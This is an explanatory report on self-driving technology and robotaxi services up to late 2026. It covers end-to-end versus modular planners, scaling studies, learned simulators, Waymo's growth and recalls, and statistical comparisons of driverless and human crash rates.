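UniAD's results came from open-loop tests, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that its developers had not shown it working in a closed loop. An open-loop test can penalise good driving. If the human in the recording overtook a cyclist and the software plans to wait behind, the test records a large error for a safe decision. But a path 40 centimetres from the human's may score well even if it scrapes a parked lorry.

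UniAD's planner shows the same conflict between avoiding collisions and copying human drivers. Hu and colleagues gave it more information about the surroundings, penalised collisions during training, and added a final step that moves the planned path away from areas other road users are likely to occupy. The collision rate three seconds ahead fell from 1.64 to 1.05 percent, but the distance from the human driver's path rose from 1.71 to 1.81 metres. A developer who judged the planner only by how closely it copied people would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The collision rates are also limited because they come from recordings, in which other drivers never react to the car.

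Researchers have since moved towards closed-loop benchmarks, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only network with 68 million parameters that trains in less than a day on one machine with eight processors. In AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator, the network outperformed Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, although Nvidia had trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected driving.

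A small team can therefore match a large company in simulation, but the result gives little idea of how often the car would crash on real streets. According to KE:SAI, earlier models with fully public data and code either used a single benchmark or needed separate tuning for each one. KE:SAI evaluated the new network more broadly, on six benchmarks, but each is still a far easier test than driving millions of miles without a human.

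### What more data and computing power buy

Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained larger ones on more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for driving. They used recordings of 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, who were in control throughout. From these they made 541 million examples, each with five seconds of history and 11 seconds of future movement to predict. They trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters.

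The models' inputs were the positions and speeds of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. Because the models did not receive raw sensor data, the study covers prediction and planning rather than a complete end-to-end system.

For the best model at each computing budget, the prediction error L fitted the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, a and b are fitted constants, and L∞ is a floor that more computation can't reduce. Because b is negative, the error above the floor shrinks as C grows, but each further reduction takes more computation. If b were −0.1, for example, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor, and removing a fifth of what remained would take another tenfold increase.

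The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63, where C is the amount of training computation, and the best number of examples grew in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model was therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, which is convenient because a car has to run its model on board with very little delay.

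Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the models to follow a route and tested them in closed-loop simulations lasting 30 seconds. Ten times a second, the software generated 128 possible paths and followed one that was typical of the group and made good progress. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training computation increased.

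In Waymo's earlier ChauffeurNet study, by contrast, the version with smaller open-loop errors drove worse. That study compared different training methods, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. Open-loop error may be useful for predicting whether a larger version of the same system will drive better, but unreliable for comparing different systems.

The study is good evidence that scale helps, but it can't be used to predict when a car will be safe enough to drive without a human. A "failure" might only mean that the car drove more cautiously than the person. Baniodeh and colleagues also warn that their range of computing budgets, a little over a hundredfold, is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop driving. They suspect that the floor in their formula comes partly from limited data and simplified inputs, in which case a system with more data and more detailed inputs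 could go below it.

Rare events remain a problem even with this much data. Over 5.6 million miles, an average American vehicle would be in about 19 police-reported crashes, and Waymo's trained drivers probably had fewer. Other road users provide some extra examples, and the team found that observing them for ten miles was about as useful as two or three miles of the car's own recorded driving. Even a collection ten times larger would contain few serious emergencies.

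### The model in Waymo's cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise between UniAD's design and EMMA's. The company calls it the Waymo Foundation Model, and it has three main parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensor fusion encoder | Quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects and describe them |
| Driving vision-language model | Uses Gemini's general knowledge to interpret unusual scenes, more slowly |
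| World decoder | Uses both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate paths for the car |

If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, the encoder may detect nothing in the way, but the vision-language model can recognise the fire as a reason to turn around or take another route. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, the encoder can react without waiting for the slower model.

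The model is end-to-end in the sense that training adjusts all three parts based on errors in the final output. Waymo's Drago Anguelov argues that the term describes how a model is trained, and that an end-to-end model can still have modules. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, but the model also produces structured outputs: identified objects, their attributes, and pieces of the road layout. Engineers can use these to check whether the encoder missed a pedestrian, even if they can't interpret every number inside it.

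Waymo's full model is too large to run in a car. The company trains large "teacher" versions and then smaller "student" versions to imitate them. It does this for the driving software, a simulator, and a "Critic" that looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations.

Before the car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks one of them or risks a collision, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer also uses AI, so an inspector could not verify it on paper like a short list of rules. Neither of Waymo's posts gives figures for how often the layer rejects a path or lets a dangerous one through. California's freeway ban of November 2026 followed repeated incidents in which Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, so the driving model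 and its checks evidently still shared a serious weakness.

### Simulators that learn

A simulator that replays recordings can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Engineers can build a three-dimensional copy of the scene, but its images degrade when the car strays too far from the recorded route. Nvidia had a similar problem earlier, when distortions in its shifted images made the human driver's path detectable.

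A learned simulator, often called a world model, generates driving scenes. Developers train it on large amounts of video to predict what the sensors would record next. In a closed-loop test, the driving software receives simulated sensor data and chooses an action, and the simulator generates the result. This cycle repeats, so the simulated traffic can respond if the car swerves.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. Further training taught the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or give the car a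 different route through a recorded scene. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Wayve's world models generate views from several cameras at once. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes one that covers driving in Britain, the United States and Germany. The next model, GAIA-3, is meant for testing driving software as well as generating video. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve reported that early studies with GAIA-3 closely matched real-world results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. The reduction is encouraging, but without the starting rate it is hard to know how many bad tests remain.

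These systems can also supply training examples. *World Engine* reconstructs driving scenes and generates dangerous variations of them, on which developers give an already trained driving model further practice. *World Engine* (2026) presents this as a remedy for the shortage of rare emergencies in recorded data. To choose which scenes are worth the effort, Xu and colleagues suggest a score:

value = w₁ × risk + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × rarity

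The developer sets the three weights. Uncertainty refers to the driving model's uncertainty about the scene, so the value falls once the model has learned to handle it. An elephant would score highly for rarity, but a cyclist hidden by a turning bus may deserve more practice because the situation is riskier and more common.

A simulator can produce a convincing image of an elephant without making it behave like one. If simulated drivers always brake when a Waymo car cuts in, the software may learn to cut in too often. Using a simulator therefore requires comparing it with reality, including in rare situations, where real data is scarcest. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the University of Warwick are investigating whether world models can be used in formal safety evaluation, through a government-funded project called DriveSafeSim. The University of York stresses that a world model is only part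 of a safety case, because engineers also have to consider what happens when sensors degrade or their assumptions fail.

Waymo writes that without a good Critic its driving software might be "grading its own homework", but the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same Foundation Model, so they could share a blind spot. Real driving is the best protection against this, because the model doesn't generate what happens on the road, such as a construction worker holding an unusual sign.

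### Should engineers keep the modules?

Few developers still defend the fully separate modules of 2007. Waymo itself says the approach turned into "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable at scale. Another weakness, according to Kapse's *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), is that errors spread from one module to the next. Training the modules jointly lets them adapt to each other's errors. In one UniAD example, the planned path remained reasonable even though the tracking module missed some objects.

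*伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Wayve's engineers argue that safety rules written in advance fail when something unexpected happens. They want the car to become more cautious when it is unsure, as a person would. Wayve says its system has driven in hundreds of cities without a detailed map or special programming for each one. This is good evidence the software can adapt to new places, but a safety driver can make a car look adaptable by preventing its worst mistakes.

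Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He pointed out that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo has an obvious interest in persuading regulators to require the safeguards it already has. But it has more experience of driverless operation than the companies it was criticising, so its conclusion deserves some weight.

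Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, also favours combined systems, in which separately built components check one another. Suppose a driving model proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and a separate checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. To reach that level without a checker, developers would have to cut the driving model's errors a hundredfold, and the remaining errors would be increasingly hard to find.

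The calculation depends heavily on the checker's errors being independent of the driving model's. If the checker makes the same error as the driving model in half of the dangerous cases, a dangerous path gets through about every 20,000 miles, which is only twice the distance without a checker. A developer can make shared errors less likely by using different sensors, training data and methods for the checker, but can't assume that they never happen. The checker also has to avoid false alarms, because braking hard for no reason is dangerous too.

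Some structure also makes debugging easier, as Boss's team had found. If a single large model produces a bad path, an engineer can retrain it with more examples like that one, but may not know whether the new version has become worse at something else. This disadvantage does not rule out using a single model, because tests in thousands of other scenes can reveal some of what got worse.

The companies' designs may be more alike than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and expects the company to add more parts that it can test separately as it prepares to sell its technology. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to a few large ones. The remaining disagreement is over how much structure to keep, and Waymo's record so far supports keeping some.

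### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

End-to-end learning and camera-only driving are separate choices, though people often treat them as the same idea because Tesla uses both. A network can learn from lidar as well as images, and IT之家 reports that Wayve designs its software to work with various types of sensor. Waymo trains its model end to end while using cameras, lidar and radar.

The main argument for cameras alone is cost. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at about ten times that of a comparably capable Tesla, although the companies dispute whether the two are comparably capable. The extra cost matters more for private cars than for taxis. If additional sensors cost $30,000 and a robotaxi drives 300,000 miles, they add 10 cents a mile, whereas someone buying a family car would pay the whole $30,000 upfront.

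Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark. A camera-only system must infer distance from images, which is harder if an object is unfamiliar or the sun is shining into the lens. Radar measures speed directly and works better in rain, fog and dust. Better software can extract more information from a poor image, but it can't detect a pedestrian if the image contains no trace of them.

UniAD's camera-only planner had an average collision rate of 0.31 percent, slightly lower than the 0.33 and 0.43 percent of two earlier systems that used lidar. This shows that good software can make up for some missing measurements, at least in open-loop tests. The systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that lidar is useless. A fairer test would remove the lidar from one system, retrain it and compare the two versions. Waymo told Axios that it had made such comparisons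 and that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together, but the article gives no figures. Nobody has yet published a comparison that settles how much lidar reduces serious crashes.

### Did end-to-end learning end the delay?

The dates are a problem for anyone who thinks driverless taxis had to wait for end-to-end software:

| Date | Service | Software |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo opens its driverless service near Phoenix to the public | Learned perception, with a planner that Waymo had described in 2018 as part learning, part explicit reasoning |
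| 2024 | Tesla's customers still supervise their cars | Tesla releases version 12, with a single network from cameras to controls |
| October 2024 | Waymo says it serves hundreds of thousands of riders every week | Anguelov sees "an opportunity to build a Waymo Foundation Model" |
| March 2025 | Waymo opens in Austin | Anguelov discusses the Foundation Model in an interview |
| June 2025 | Tesla starts a pilot in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat | Tesla's end-to-end software |
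| December 2025 | Waymo is running driverless services in several cities | Waymo says the Foundation Model powers its driving software |
| September 2026 | Wayve and Uber begin public rides in London, with drivers on board | Wayve's end-to-end software |

The October 2024 quotation is from Waymo (2024), and the interview is TWIML AI's *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov* (2025). Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides for four years when Anguelov spoke of the model as an opportunity, so the first driverless service did not require a complete end-to-end system.

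The case against crediting the new software is weaker for the later expansion. Waymo replaced its older components gradually, and its posts don't date the switch, so parts of the Foundation Model may have been in the cars before December 2025. The company says its AI strategy helped it bring the service to more riders faster. This is plausible, since a model that adapts to new streets should reduce the work of opening in each city. But by then Waymo also had more money, more cars and years of operating experience, and it has published nothing that separates the effects of these from the effect of the software.

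Tesla's history is better evidence that end-to-end learning helped. Its older software had failed to meet Musk's forecasts for years, but the company started carrying passengers in Austin within about 18 months of version 12. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 as a turning point for the wider industry. But Tesla kept an employee in the car at first, so the new software did not immediately remove the need for supervision.

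Wayve has used end-to-end learning since its founding in 2017 and had raised $2.8 billion by July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Its London rides are supervised (Wayve, 2026), and its September 2026 agreement with Mercedes-Benz is for "driving assistance" (Musa, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, 2026). Wayve started eight years after Google and has raised far less than Waymo, and Tesla chose not to use lidar, so software design alone doesn't explain why Wayve and Tesla were later than Waymo.

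## Robotaxi services, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. By March 2026 it was providing ten times as many, and Tesla, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and several Chinese companies had also begun carrying passengers without a driver. With thousands of cars on the road, mistakes too rare to show up in a small fleet began to happen regularly, and in 2026 Waymo twice stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

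### Waymo's growth

| Date | Paid rides a week | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | 3 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | 15 |

Waymo or its parent, Alphabet, announced these round numbers, which grew by about 11 percent a month between May 2024 and March 2026. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that in November the company still put its total at more than half a million. That figure is a minimum, so growth may have continued, but Waymo had announced every earlier milestone promptly.

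California's figures are more precise because the state collects them. Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard calculates that this was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the previous peak, in April. At the old national growth rate, an 8 percent increase would have taken about three weeks. Waymo's growth since the spring has therefore probably come largely from new cities.

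Waymo's service is still far from profitable. Alphabet reports Waymo's results with those of several smaller businesses in a division called Other Bets. The division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

### Fleets and cities

Waymo's passengers ride without a human driver, at any hour in its established cities, and anyone with the app can pay for a trip. In Austin and Atlanta, they book through Uber. Waymo doesn't publish fleet sizes by city, but Bloomberg estimated most of them in September 2026. Herger (2026) lists these estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, with areas in square kilometres, which the table converts to square miles.

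| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | More than 150 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 |
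| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 60 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 |

San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have roughly 70 percent of these cars, so counting cities overstates how widespread the service is. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo began gradually opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up.

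Starting service in a new city now takes much less time than it did at first. Waymo needed about four years to get from its first tests in the Phoenix suburbs to a public driverless service. It announced plans for Tampa in November 2025 and opened there a little over nine months later. The comparison is reasonably fair because the first Phoenix service covered 50 square miles, about the same area as the Dallas or Houston service today.

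The main reason is that Waymo didn't have to repeat most of the work it did in its first city. The software had to learn to yield to cyclists, merge and cope with double-parked vans, and those skills carry over to other cities. Waymo also had to work out how to argue the cars were safe, train remote staff and run a depot without drivers. In a new city, it mostly has to learn what is different, such as the local rules, the layout of junctions and the weather. It still maps the streets, but it has largely automated that job. Paoletto describes the later steps as trials on a closed course followed by phased testing on public roads.

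Expanding within a city is even faster. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week, about five times the area of its entire Phoenix service in 2020 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Regulatory approval can take longer than the technical work. In late 2025 Waymo told CBS News that it would start carrying riders in San Diego in mid-2026, but California's utilities regulator did not approve the expansion until mid-August.

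### Why nearly half the miles carry nobody

A robotaxi drives empty on its way to a pick-up. It also drives empty between rides, when it returns to a depot to charge or moves somewhere busier. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard. Hubbard's figures make it possible to work out what changed:

| California, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
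|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.1 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles per ride with a passenger | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| Miles per ride without a passenger | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Share of miles without a passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |

Passengers took longer trips, which on its own would have cut the share of miles driven empty to about 39 percent. But the cars also drove over a mile more without a passenger for each ride. Most of that increase came from miles with no ride assigned, which rose by 50 percent, rather than from driving to pick-ups.

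Hubbard suggests three causes and notes that the data can't distinguish between them. One is that the fleet outgrew demand. Waymo's California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, while the number of cars kept rising. The timing fits, but surplus cars add empty miles only if they drive around instead of parking.

Waymo was also preparing to expand. Its California filing covered 18 counties, up from five, and more than three times as many census tracts. Cars that drive around a new area before service opens there add miles but no rides, which would explain why unassigned miles rose so much faster than other miles.

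Third, cars may have been badly placed while they had only partial access to freeways. This explanation is weaker, because Waymo had also stopped freeway rides for about half of the previous quarter, when the empty share was much lower. A mixture of surplus cars and preparation for new areas seems most likely.

Waymo's cars drove about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.7 in the spring. The empty miles are expensive because they use electricity, add wear to the car and sometimes require help from remote staff.

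### Tesla removes the monitor

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars. Invited customers paid a flat fee, and the service ran from six in the morning until midnight. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but an employee in the front passenger seat was responsible for watching the road and could stop the car, so the rides were not driverless in the sense that Waymo's were.

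In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee on board. The change spread slowly. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors.

Tesla's mileage then grew quickly. The company had reported 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and announced on 3 September that the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Its average rose from under 15,000 miles a week in the first half of the year to about 100,000 a week in the six weeks between those reports. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor.

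Musk declared that the race between Tesla and Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average in Austin, 406,000 miles a week, which was several months old. Across the country, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, seven times Tesla's record of 558,000. Tesla's growth was still impressive, from almost no unmonitored miles at the start of the year.

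On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not explain whether the total included miles with a monitor. Even if Tesla had matched its weekly record every week from early September to mid-October, it would have reached only about 4.6 million unmonitored miles, and would then have needed about 840,000 a week to reach 10 million by 2 December. That is possible, because its Austin mileage had just jumped by 30 percent in one week, but the total may well include monitored driving.

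Kothari reports a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis, most of them in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions than in many other states. These robotaxis include the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. Tesla plans to start using it in Miami on 10 December.

Because a Cybercab has no driving controls, an employee who reaches a stuck one can't get in and drive it away. According to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk told shareholders that Cybercabs do get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely, which is different from remote assistance.

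### Zoox, Motional and the Chinese companies

Zoox built its taxi from scratch, with two rows of seats facing each other and no driver's seat. In September 2025 it began offering free rides in Las Vegas between a few fixed destinations on and near the Strip. In November it extended free rides to people on a waiting list in San Francisco. Zoox could not charge for rides because its vehicles needed an exemption from federal rules written for cars with steering wheels, and the exemption it had covered only demonstrations. It had about 50 vehicles at the time.

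According to AIAIAI.FYI, Uber and Motional, a developer backed by Hyundai, removed the safety drivers from their Las Vegas robotaxis on 2 December 2026, giving the city another driverless service.

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs the largest service outside the United States. At the end of October 2025, it reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, the number of paid rides Waymo had announced that April. The figures are not quite equivalent, because Baidu counts driverless rides and Waymo counts paid ones. Baidu said it was present in 22 cities, including some where it was still testing.

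Pony.ai, another Chinese developer, had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and charged for driverless rides in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide had nearly 750 and began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi that month through Uber's app, becoming one of the first companies to charge for driverless rides in the Middle East.

| Service | Who is in the car | Where it runs | Can the public pay? | Size |
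|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Passengers only | 15 US metropolitan areas, on surface streets | Yes | 4,488 cars (November 2026) |
| Tesla | Passengers only in its unmonitored cars | Mostly Texas and Florida | Yes | More than 1,300 cars (December 2026) |
| Zoox | Passengers only | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | Not in 2025 | About 50 vehicles (November 2025) |
| Baidu | Passengers only on its driverless rides | Wuhan and other cities, mostly in China | Yes | More than 250,000 rides a week (October 2025) |
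| Pony.ai | Passengers only on its driverless rides | Four large Chinese cities | Yes | 961 cars (November 2025) |
| WeRide | Passengers only on its driverless rides | Abu Dhabi and parts of China | Yes | Nearly 750 cars (October 2025) |

The Chinese companies and Zoox were all expanding when they gave these figures, so their fleets are probably much larger now.

### Driverless trucks

Trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody on board. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Its rival Kodiak was still completing its safety case in December 2026 before starting driverless runs on Interstate 45 in Texas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* explains that California had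 no driverless heavy trucks, partly because unions opposed them. The state's new rules of April 2026 allow companies to test them. Driverless trucks are attractive because they need no rest breaks and can run almost all day, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) notes. But a loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car, and it would spend most of its time on highways, where Waymo has recently had the most trouble.

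### Mistakes across a whole fleet

A company can test self-driving cars for years without meeting a problem that becomes routine once its fleet grows. A mistake that happens once every million miles would occur about once in 19 years for one car driving 1,000 miles a week, but about four times a week across Waymo's fleet, which drives 3.9 million miles a week.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Austin school district then counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year and late November, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 cars. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but they decide individually, while Waymo's cars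 run the same software and would all keep making the same error until the company corrected it.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the road while they waited for replies from remote workers. The cars were programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

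If 1,000 cars each need a two-minute answer once every ten hours, four workers could handle the load. If dead traffic lights mean every car needs an answer once every ten minutes, the company needs 200 workers. A precaution that is harmless when one car has a problem can therefore block streets when all the cars have the same problem. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's cars also drove onto flooded roads. Standing water can look like a flat, empty road, and a map made in dry weather doesn't show how deep the water is. Human drivers have the same difficulty, but they may know that a certain underpass always floods or notice other drivers turning back.

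### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and five months later its cars began driving into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a driver.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone |
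| 19 April | Five more events of the same kind occurred in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings, and restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricted freeway driving again |
| 1 June | Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information |
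| 8 June | The board decided on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo began updating the software |
| 25 June | Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" |
| 29 June | All the cars able to drive without a human had the update |

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Several cars met similar closures and responded in the same way, so their mistakes were not independent.

According to the recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For instance, a car might avoid slow traffic ahead by moving into the empty lane beyond the cones, even though that lane was closed for construction.

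News reports date the return to freeways about a month later than NHTSA does. Popa puts it in late July, and Hubbard at the end of that month, more than two months after the pause began. The dates may refer to different stages. NHTSA's date, 25 June, is when Waymo "began" to resume, and some cars were still waiting for the new software. Waymo probably started with a few cars, or without passengers, and let the public back on freeways in late July. The California data fit this explanation, since rides there stayed low in July and August and rose by about 24 percent in September. NHTSA's report is dated 2 July, too early to cover the later stage.

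Despite the repair, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. The California DMV's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the US 101 incidents.

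Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and they could fail to stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counted the June recall as the company's sixth, which would make these its seventh and eighth.

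### Recalls, software fixes and smaller operating areas

Waymo's cars usually stay in service during a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify NHTSA, describe the problem and provide a remedy, which puts the defect on the public record and allows the agency to check the company's response. Waymo owns all its cars, so it has no customers or dealers to contact.

A recall alone does not make a car safer. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo filed the recall for the closed-lane fault in November before it had a final remedy. Until it has one, the only protection is keeping the cars off freeways.

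In June Waymo updated the software on its whole driverless fleet in 13 days, far faster than a carmaker could get thousands of private owners to visit a dealer. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also collected better information about planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. These were sensible responses to the April and May incidents, but they did not cover every situation the cars met in November.

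A company can remove a danger immediately by shrinking its operating area, even if it does not yet understand the cause. Waymo stopped freeway rides the day after the May incidents, four weeks before it began updating the software. But trips across a large city take longer on surface streets, and some passengers will choose another way to travel. Waymo's California rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, although the freeway pause may not explain the whole drop.

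Waymo can decide for itself when to return to freeways outside California, but in California it must first convince the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has set no date. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

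## How driverless cars compare with human drivers

By early 2016, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles under automated control, too few to show whether they injured people less often than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, so researchers can now make comparisons that were not possible in 2016.

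### How many miles a comparison needs

Suppose a fleet's true rate of fatal accidents is r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small. A long run without a death would be unlikely if r were high, so it is evidence that r is low. For confidence C that the true rate is below r, the fleet must drive

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In 2013, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, a distance found by dividing −ln(0.05), or about 3, by the 2013 rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

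| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed to show that a fleet is 20 percent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet needs to drive only about a seventieth as far to test its injury rate. The last column shows how far a more realistic fleet, which does crash but 20 percent less often than people, would have to drive for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect.

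Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Waymo did not do so, and it collected most of its driverless miles while running a taxi service. At its pace in the spring of 2026, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Waymo therefore obtained the strongest statistical evidence about its cars years after deciding they were safe enough to carry the public.

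### Waymo's results

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crashes in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

For each type of crash, Waymo reports the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, so the approximate counts can be calculated. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 94.8 percent. That implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers (55 / 0.948) and about three for Waymo.

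| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

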